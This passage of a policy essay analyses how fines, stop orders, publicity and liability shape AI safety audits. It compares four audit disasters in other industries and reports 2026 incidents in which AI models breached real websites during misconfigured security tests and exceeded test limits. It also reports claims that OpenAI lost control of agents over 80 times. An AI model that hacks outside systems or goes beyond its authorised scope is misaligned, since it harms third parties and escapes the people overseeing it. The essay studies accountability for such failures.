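Better access for auditors mainly raises the chance that they find a breach. In this example, perfect access would only double the developer's expected cost, still leaving it $98 million ahead. The regulator's reluctance to impose fines is a bigger problem than limited access. But even if every breach led to a fine, a $10 million fine couldn't deter a breach worth $100 million to the developer.

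The Illinois penalties are smaller still. With the same chances, the maximum fine for a first violation has an expected cost of $100,000. Under the FRONTIER Act, fines for a 100-day breach could reach $100 million, with an expected cost of $10 million.

An order stopping the release deters more than a $10 million penalty because it takes away the $100 million the developer was trying to gain. The $300 million in the table is that loss plus $200 million in sales missed while the developer reruns its tests. Breaching becomes unprofitable only if the regulator has this power and the chances also improve. With the same improvement but a $10 million penalty, the expected cost would be only $5.4 million.

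A stop order also has to come in time. An Illinois auditor visits once a year, so a model could be released months before the auditor finds the missing test. The regulator might still shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model like gpt-oss after people had downloaded it. Requiring an auditor's approval before release would solve the timing problem, but with so few auditors, it could delay safe models for weeks or push auditors into approving models they had barely examined.

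The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about money, but some executives will obey a law because it is the law. Some breaches are also accidents, such as when Anthropic finished evaluations three days late, and telling the developer may be enough to fix those. The calculation matters most when executives knowingly make an expensive decision, such as whether to miss a launch date.

### Whether publicity could do the regulator's job

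Customers could impose a much larger penalty than the Illinois Attorney General could. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $200 million if its sales fell by 1% for a year. If 25% of reported breaches led to a loss on that scale, the expected cost of the breach in the example would be $20 million. Supporters of compulsory publication hope that customers will respond in this way. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, says the act would keep "Congress, courts, and the American people" informed.

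The Indonesian road audits give this some support, because theft fell most where village heads would soon face voters. But those villagers used the road themselves and heard the auditors' findings read aloud at an open meeting. A hospital choosing an AI model would read the developer's own summary and a redacted report. It might not know whether skipping a test was serious, and if every leading developer had a similar finding, it would have no better developer to choose.

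Customers and insurers also won't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and a disaster does $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for 1% of it. The insurer would therefore have much less reason than the public to insist on the weapons test.

Regulators can act for people who aren't customers, and there is somewhat better evidence from other industries that their involvement helps. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. But a regulator with the power to act might not use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce "may" stop a dangerous model but doesn't have to, and no other federal official could stop one on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

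One remedy is to give several bodies the power to act. The FRONTIER Act would let state Attorneys General sign up to receive reports and sue if the federal Attorney General hasn't. If one state Attorney General also had an independent 25% chance of imposing the fine, the chance that either the state or the federal Attorney General would impose it would be about 44%, and the expected cost in the example would rise from $1 million to $1.75 million. That helps, but much less than a larger penalty would.

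Publicity and regulation can also reinforce each other. An Attorney General risks little by ignoring a confidential report, but if the report was published, they may have to explain their inaction after a disaster. Publicity alone probably isn't enough to change a decision worth $100 million, because the developer can expect most customers to miss the report or stay anyway.

### Whether harsher penalties make people less candid

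A larger penalty also gives everyone involved more reason to keep quiet. Suppose the auditor knows that reporting the skipped test could cost her client $300 million. She may decide that the test on the earlier version was close enough, and that the developer "substantially complied", as the Illinois law allows her to conclude. If her chance of reporting a breach she has found falls from 80% to 20%, the expected cost to the developer is

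0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × $300 million = $7.5 million.

That is still more than the $1 million the developer faced under the $10 million fine, so the harsher penalty deters more. But outsiders would hear about only 10% of breaches instead of 40%, so customers would have less to react to and other developers would have fewer mistakes to learn from.

In Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant, many auditors understated pollution, perhaps because the penalty was so harsh. But the same audit firms reported more honestly on plants that didn't choose or pay them, although the regulator could close those plants too. Harsh penalties therefore seem most likely to discourage honest reporting when the auditor depends on the client.

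The FRONTIER Act tries to give its licensed verifiers the opposite incentive. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that stays silent about a problem therefore risks losing its licence. The rule could also produce defensive reports of the kind Power described, in which a verifier recommends every precaution it can think of and the one urgent warning is hard to find.

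Developers can respond to penalties by promising less. Illinois fines developers that break their own frameworks, so a cautious developer might delete its promise to run a weapons-related test. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the act would have a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would limit how much developers could remove.

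Staff may also be reluctant to speak. The Illinois bill protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include the outside auditor, so an engineer who knows about the skipped test would have clearer legal protection if she told the Attorney General than if she told the auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, the omission could matter a good deal. Adding auditors to the list would be a simple fix. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no whistleblower section.

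Confidential reporting to a regulator could make developers more willing to admit mistakes. Both measures already keep some material from the public. In Illinois, for example, people can't use public records requests to obtain incident reports or an auditor's working papers. But the Attorney General who reads a confidential report can also sue over it, and neither measure guarantees a smaller fine for a developer that comes forward.

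The original example shows why that promise might be needed. Suppose the developer's own staff discover that they skipped the test. If the company stays silent, its expected fine is $1 million. If it reports itself, the regulator is certain to know, and the 25% chance of a $10 million fine makes the expected fine $2.5 million. An 80% discount for self-reporting would cut that to $500,000, which is less than the expected fine for staying silent.

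In general, the discount has to be larger than the chance that the breach would otherwise stay hidden, which is 60% here. With a better auditor, who finds 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those she finds, any discount above 28% would be enough. Strict audits and lenient treatment of self-reporting therefore work well together. A regulator would still need to exclude deliberate breaches from the discount, or developers might skip a test, launch early and report it afterwards.

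Confidentiality also prevents customers from responding to a breach and the public from knowing whether a regulator is handling it well or doing nothing. A regulator could keep a report secret for 90 days while the developer fixed the problem, and then publish it. Starting in 2029, Illinois will instead publish anonymous summaries of safety incidents every year. Because there are only a handful of large developers, readers may be able to guess which company each summary describes, and a developer deciding whether to report an incident may anticipate this.

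## Who is blamed when an audited organisation fails

An audit may fail to prevent harm because the auditor misses a breach or because nobody acts on the one she reports. Some critics of audits predict that the audited organisation will then point to its certificate and escape blame. Four disasters in other industries offer a rough test of this prediction, because in each an auditor or certifier had approved something beforehand. Famous failures like these can show who is held responsible afterwards, but not how often audits prevent harm.

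### Four disasters after a clean report

Arthur Andersen certified that the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, fairly presented its finances. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits through partnerships that it controlled, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's partners had met early that year to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, and kept it. The firm also took one of its own accounting experts off Enron's affairs after he objected to the company's methods and Enron complained about him. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

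Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress that he wasn't an accountant and had relied on people who were. A jury still convicted him of fraud in 2006, and he spent about 12 years in custody. Another jury had convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from its banks and very little from Andersen.

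In January 2019 a mining waste dam near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable four months earlier. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor, the ratio of the dam's strength to the load on it, of 1.09 for the type of collapse that later happened. A dam with a safety factor of 1 is on the point of failing, and experts advising the mine's owner, Vale, had recommended at least 1.3. One engineer had warned colleagues in an email that the dam might not pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway.

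After the collapse, Vale pointed out that TÜV SÜD had certified the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the Brazilian authorities. Prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide, but six years after the collapse no court had convicted anyone.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the implants' design and PIP's quality system, but its role did not include testing finished implants. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone, but it never examined PIP's purchase records, which might have revealed the fraud.

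PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted deceiving the inspectors but insisted that the silicone was safe. A French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. PIP was already bankrupt, so the women sued TÜV Rheinland. Courts disagreed for years about whether it was liable. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

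A fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers in September 2012. Many died because the exits were locked and the windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. RINA had relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor, so it may have known very little about the building.

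Pakistani investigators first blamed the owners, then concluded that extortionists had started the fire. The owners testified that they had received demands for money. In 2020, a court sentenced two men to death for arson and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison, but an appeal court later overturned the life sentences. The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, had defended itself by citing favourable inspections it had commissioned. It eventually agreed to pay the victims more than $5 million, but no court held RINA liable.

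| Case | Criminal convictions | Who paid most | Where the blame mainly fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Enron's executives; Andersen, until the Supreme Court overturned the verdict | Enron's banks | Both the auditor and the audited firm |
| Brumadinho | None after six years | Vale | The audited firm, though prosecutors charged staff of both |
| PIP | PIP's founder and other managers | TÜV Rheinland faced the main claims | The audited firm for the crime, the certifier for compensation |
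| Ali Enterprises | Two arsonists | A customer, KiK | Neither the factory's owners nor the certifier |

These cases mostly count against the strong claim that a certificate shields an audited organisation from blame. Skilling went to prison and Vale paid billions despite their clean reports. The owners in Karachi did escape blame, but the finding of arson probably helped them much more than the certificate did.

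The cases support only a weaker claim, that in at least three of them someone used an earlier audit or inspection as a defence, and in all four the victims had one more organisation to sue. Staff at Andersen and TÜV SÜD saw the danger, so those firms deserved much of the blame they received. The PIP case comes closest to blame shifting, because the company that committed the fraud had no money left and the company it had deceived did.

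Many of the people who were harmed received little compensation from anyone. Scholl makes this point about bad accounts, where the losses fall largely on lenders and shareholders who had no part in preparing or checking them.

### To whom an auditor owes a duty

A victim who sues an auditor for negligence usually has to show that the auditor owed her a duty of care. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that showed a rubber importer to be worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. New York's highest court ruled that the lender couldn't sue the auditors for negligence alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The auditors could still be liable for fraud, including for vouching for accounts they didn't genuinely believe.

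Britain's House of Lords took a similar view in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought a company whose accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million, and claimed that the accounts should have shown a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed their duty to the shareholders as a group, to help them supervise the directors, and not to an investor deciding whether to buy shares.

Under rules like these, a hospital that loses money because it trusted an audit of the imagined developer might have no claim against the auditor. Some American states, however, let people sue if the auditor knew that they in particular would rely on the report. California, where several frontier developers are based, mostly limits negligence claims to the auditor's client, with an exception for people the auditor specifically intended to influence.

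Courts have been more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 1998 an English court held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. The victim of a weapon made with an AI model would have a harder case, because the auditor's mistake would have led to the injury only through a criminal's actions. But her claim wouldn't necessarily fail just because she had never read the audit.

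Whom victims sue also depends partly on who can pay. Suppose a disaster causes $1 billion of damage, and a court finds a developer 90% at fault and its auditor 10%. The developer has only $100 million left. Under joint and several liability, where each wrongdoer can owe the whole sum, the victims could demand the remaining $900 million from the auditor, despite its minor share of the fault. Under proportionate liability, the auditor would owe only $100 million, and the victims would never recover $800 million of their losses because the developer is bankrupt.

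In frontier AI, the auditor is probably poorer than the developer, since most specialist evaluators are tiny compared with OpenAI or Google. A consulting firm such as Accenture, or any auditor with good insurance, is a more attractive target for a lawsuit, but only if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. For smaller harms, victims have strong reason to sue the developer first.

### When a certificate becomes a defence

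An audit can also help a company in court without making anyone else liable. American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating grievance procedures and written policies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges in discrimination cases gradually came to treat these measures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. She and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference increased over the period.

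Edelman's work concerns employment, and judges might scrutinise a company more closely if its model had helped to kill people. But her team found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe directly, and whether a developer took catastrophic risk seriously is also hard to observe. A developer might show the court its framework, its risk reports and three years of clean compliance reviews. The victims' lawyer would then have to persuade the judge that a company can have all of these and still be careless.

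A safe harbour turns this informal advantage into a legal rule by reducing the liability of anyone who meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers includes one to give developers a reason to volunteer. But a developer protected in this way has less to gain from exceeding the auditor's requirements.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and would have to pay for all of it, so its expected liability is $10 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million would halve the risk and save the developer $5 million, so it buys the safeguard. Now suppose that passing an audit removes 90% of the developer's liability, and the audit doesn't require this safeguard. Adding it would then save the developer only $500,000. The developer would be better off leaving the risk at 1%, but the public would face $5 million more in expected damage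 than with the safeguard.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let a developer use its certificate as a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The signed act mainly regulates auditors, so how much a certificate helps a developer after a disaster may depend on judges and juries. They can treat an audit as some evidence of reasonable care even where no statute requires it. A jury can also hear what the auditor left out, but a statutory defence might end the case before that evidence is heard.

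Defenders of safe harbours can reply that a legislature could withdraw the protection from a developer that misled its auditor or knew of a danger the audit had missed. PIP would have lost its protection under that rule, and Vale might have too, because it knew about the low safety factor. But the developer in the calculation would keep its protection, because it deceived nobody.

### One testing firm and three developers

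No AI developer with a clean audit of its safety framework has had a disaster yet. The closest cases are accidents in the summer of 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests involving the security company Irregular.

OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had set up an exercise in which OpenAI's models had to find hidden information by attacking a simulated target. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because the test environment was misconfigured. The target's invented name also happened to match a real website's address. A model attacked the real site through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for it. Irregular told OpenAI about the accident on 29 July, paused the tests and started its own investigation.

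Meta announced a similar breach by its model Muse Spark 1.1 a day after OpenAI published this account. Its spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations, had attributed the error to "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Anthropic thus accepted part of the blame, while Meta's spokesman placed all of it on Irregular. Both accounts may be accurate, since Irregular's work for the two companies could have differed.

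OpenAI's wording falls somewhere between the two. It named Irregular and said the fault was in the test environment, but did not say who had made the error. It also promised to review how it handles outside tests, including how it agrees their scope, when it lets a tester lower a model's safeguards, and when a test must stop. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Hindustan Times, *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*).

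According to Hindustan Times, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular also said that no problems remained open and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. So one small company's test environment exposed three of the largest developers to the same accident, which is a risk of having so few evaluators.

OpenAI also reported a separate accident at the UK AISI, which had given models internet access so that they would behave more like real attackers. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that it hadn't explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, and that this may have contributed. An evaluator that publishes its own possible mistake makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly, even if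 developers then quote the admission.

These accidents don't show what happens when a certificate turns out to be wrong, because Irregular was running a test and hadn't vouched for Meta's safety. If its staff set up the test badly, they directly helped to cause the break-in. An auditor who wrongly approves a framework contributes less directly, by failing to stop something that the developer does. People should therefore be careful about citing the Irregular accidents as proof that audits shift blame, although the accidents do show how readily a developer names an outsider when one is involved.

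Naming the contractor may also have legal advantages. Under the common law, a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, although courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work. Letting a model with lowered safeguards practise hacking might well count as such work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers must make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, whether during testing or after release.

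### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

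Both sides cite outside reviews. The state argues that the breach wasn't a freak event because "OpenAI and third parties" have since found similar attacks. OpenAI defends itself by pointing to its cooperation with outsiders. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman listed publishing independent reports among the steps the company had taken. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "commissioned and published" one.

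OpenAI had used this defence before, when Congressman Greg Casar asked it about the summer's incidents and it referred him to independent work by METR and Redwood, among other sources. Casar called the answer "insufficient" because he had asked for the logs and OpenAI hadn't released them.

Outsiders had also found only part of the problem. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than outside researchers had discovered or OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The count is OpenAI's own, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that it doesn't mean anyone has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Still, an official with the power to investigate got a figure that voluntary reviewers hadn't. Reviewers have sometimes forced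 disclosure too. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies revealed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

The state named two OpenAI organisations as defendants and no testing firm, although it left room to add up to 100 others. Four campaign groups had sued five developers a few days earlier, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) doesn't list an evaluator as a defendant either. These choices of defendant are weak evidence against the prediction that auditors will be blamed, because nobody had certified that OpenAI was following its framework. If an auditor had certified this in June, OpenAI would surely have mentioned it in November, and the state might have sued the auditor.

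A critical review could have the opposite effect. Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and METR had warned developers two months earlier that agents facing hard tasks often exceeded their authority. A company that has received such a warning will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. This is probably the best answer to the claim that audits spread responsibility, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against an audit.

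The penalties are difficult to predict. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two organisations would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a basic audit to cost. A court might instead count every customer whom OpenAI misled, and then the total could reach billions. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

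A court order could matter more than the money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could require better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not get that account if the two sides settle. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court imposed outside review, that review would be much less useful as a sign of the developer's good intentions.

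### Keeping responsibility with the developer

Lawmakers can reduce blame shifting by giving no immunity to developers that pass an audit. Passing would still count as evidence of care, and a jury could decide how much weight to give it. But fewer developers would volunteer for audits, since a future plaintiff might obtain the auditor's record of their faults. Compulsory audits avoid this problem. Where audits stay voluntary, a legislature could offer lower fines to developers that report and fix what their auditors find, without limiting victims' right to compensation.

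Executives could also sign for the remaining risk. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. The first to stand trial under that rule, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Many companies responded to the rule by having junior managers sign certificates for their superiors. For AI, a law could require the person who approves a release to sign personally, and not accept other people's signatures as a substitute.

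An auditor should state what she didn't check, but the PIP case shows why that isn't enough. TÜV Rheinland could truthfully say that testing implants wasn't part of its job. In 2017, the European Union's highest court reached a sensible compromise in a German patient's case. It held that certifiers like TÜV Rheinland have no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, but must act if they see evidence that a product may not meet the rules. A similar rule would have applied to the auditor of the imagined release, who noticed that the framework ignored attacks spread over many conversations but kept quiet because his contract didn't cover it. The drawback is that auditors would report many doubtful suspicions to protect themselves, and some might avoid looking at anything outside their contract.

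Making auditors liable for negligence would give them a reason to be careful, but a fairly weak one where disasters are rare and auditors are small. Suppose an extra month of work costs an auditor $300,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The public gains $5 million on average. If the auditor can lose at most its $20 million in assets, the extra work saves it only $10,000 on average (0.05% × $20 million), so it won't do the work just to avoid being sued.

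Larger insurance policies would help, if insurers would sell them, but evaluators would have to pay the premiums, and non-profits such as METR might decide that the work wasn't worth the risk. A cap on damages would keep more evaluators in the field but leave victims with more of the loss. Regulators could also fine auditors for careless work whether or not a disaster follows. Moderate, fairly frequent fines are easier to insure against than an enormous penalty that almost never comes, and they probably deter carelessness better.

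For tests like Irregular's, the simplest rule is to make the developer liable to victims for any harm its model causes, and let it recover money from the tester if the tester was careless. The owner of a hacked website wouldn't have to work out which of two companies had misconfigured a computer. But a developer that has to pay for its testers' mistakes will want to approve how they work. OpenAI's promised review already covers requests for internet access and weaker safeguards, and a developer could use the same kind of review to block a test it expects to fail.
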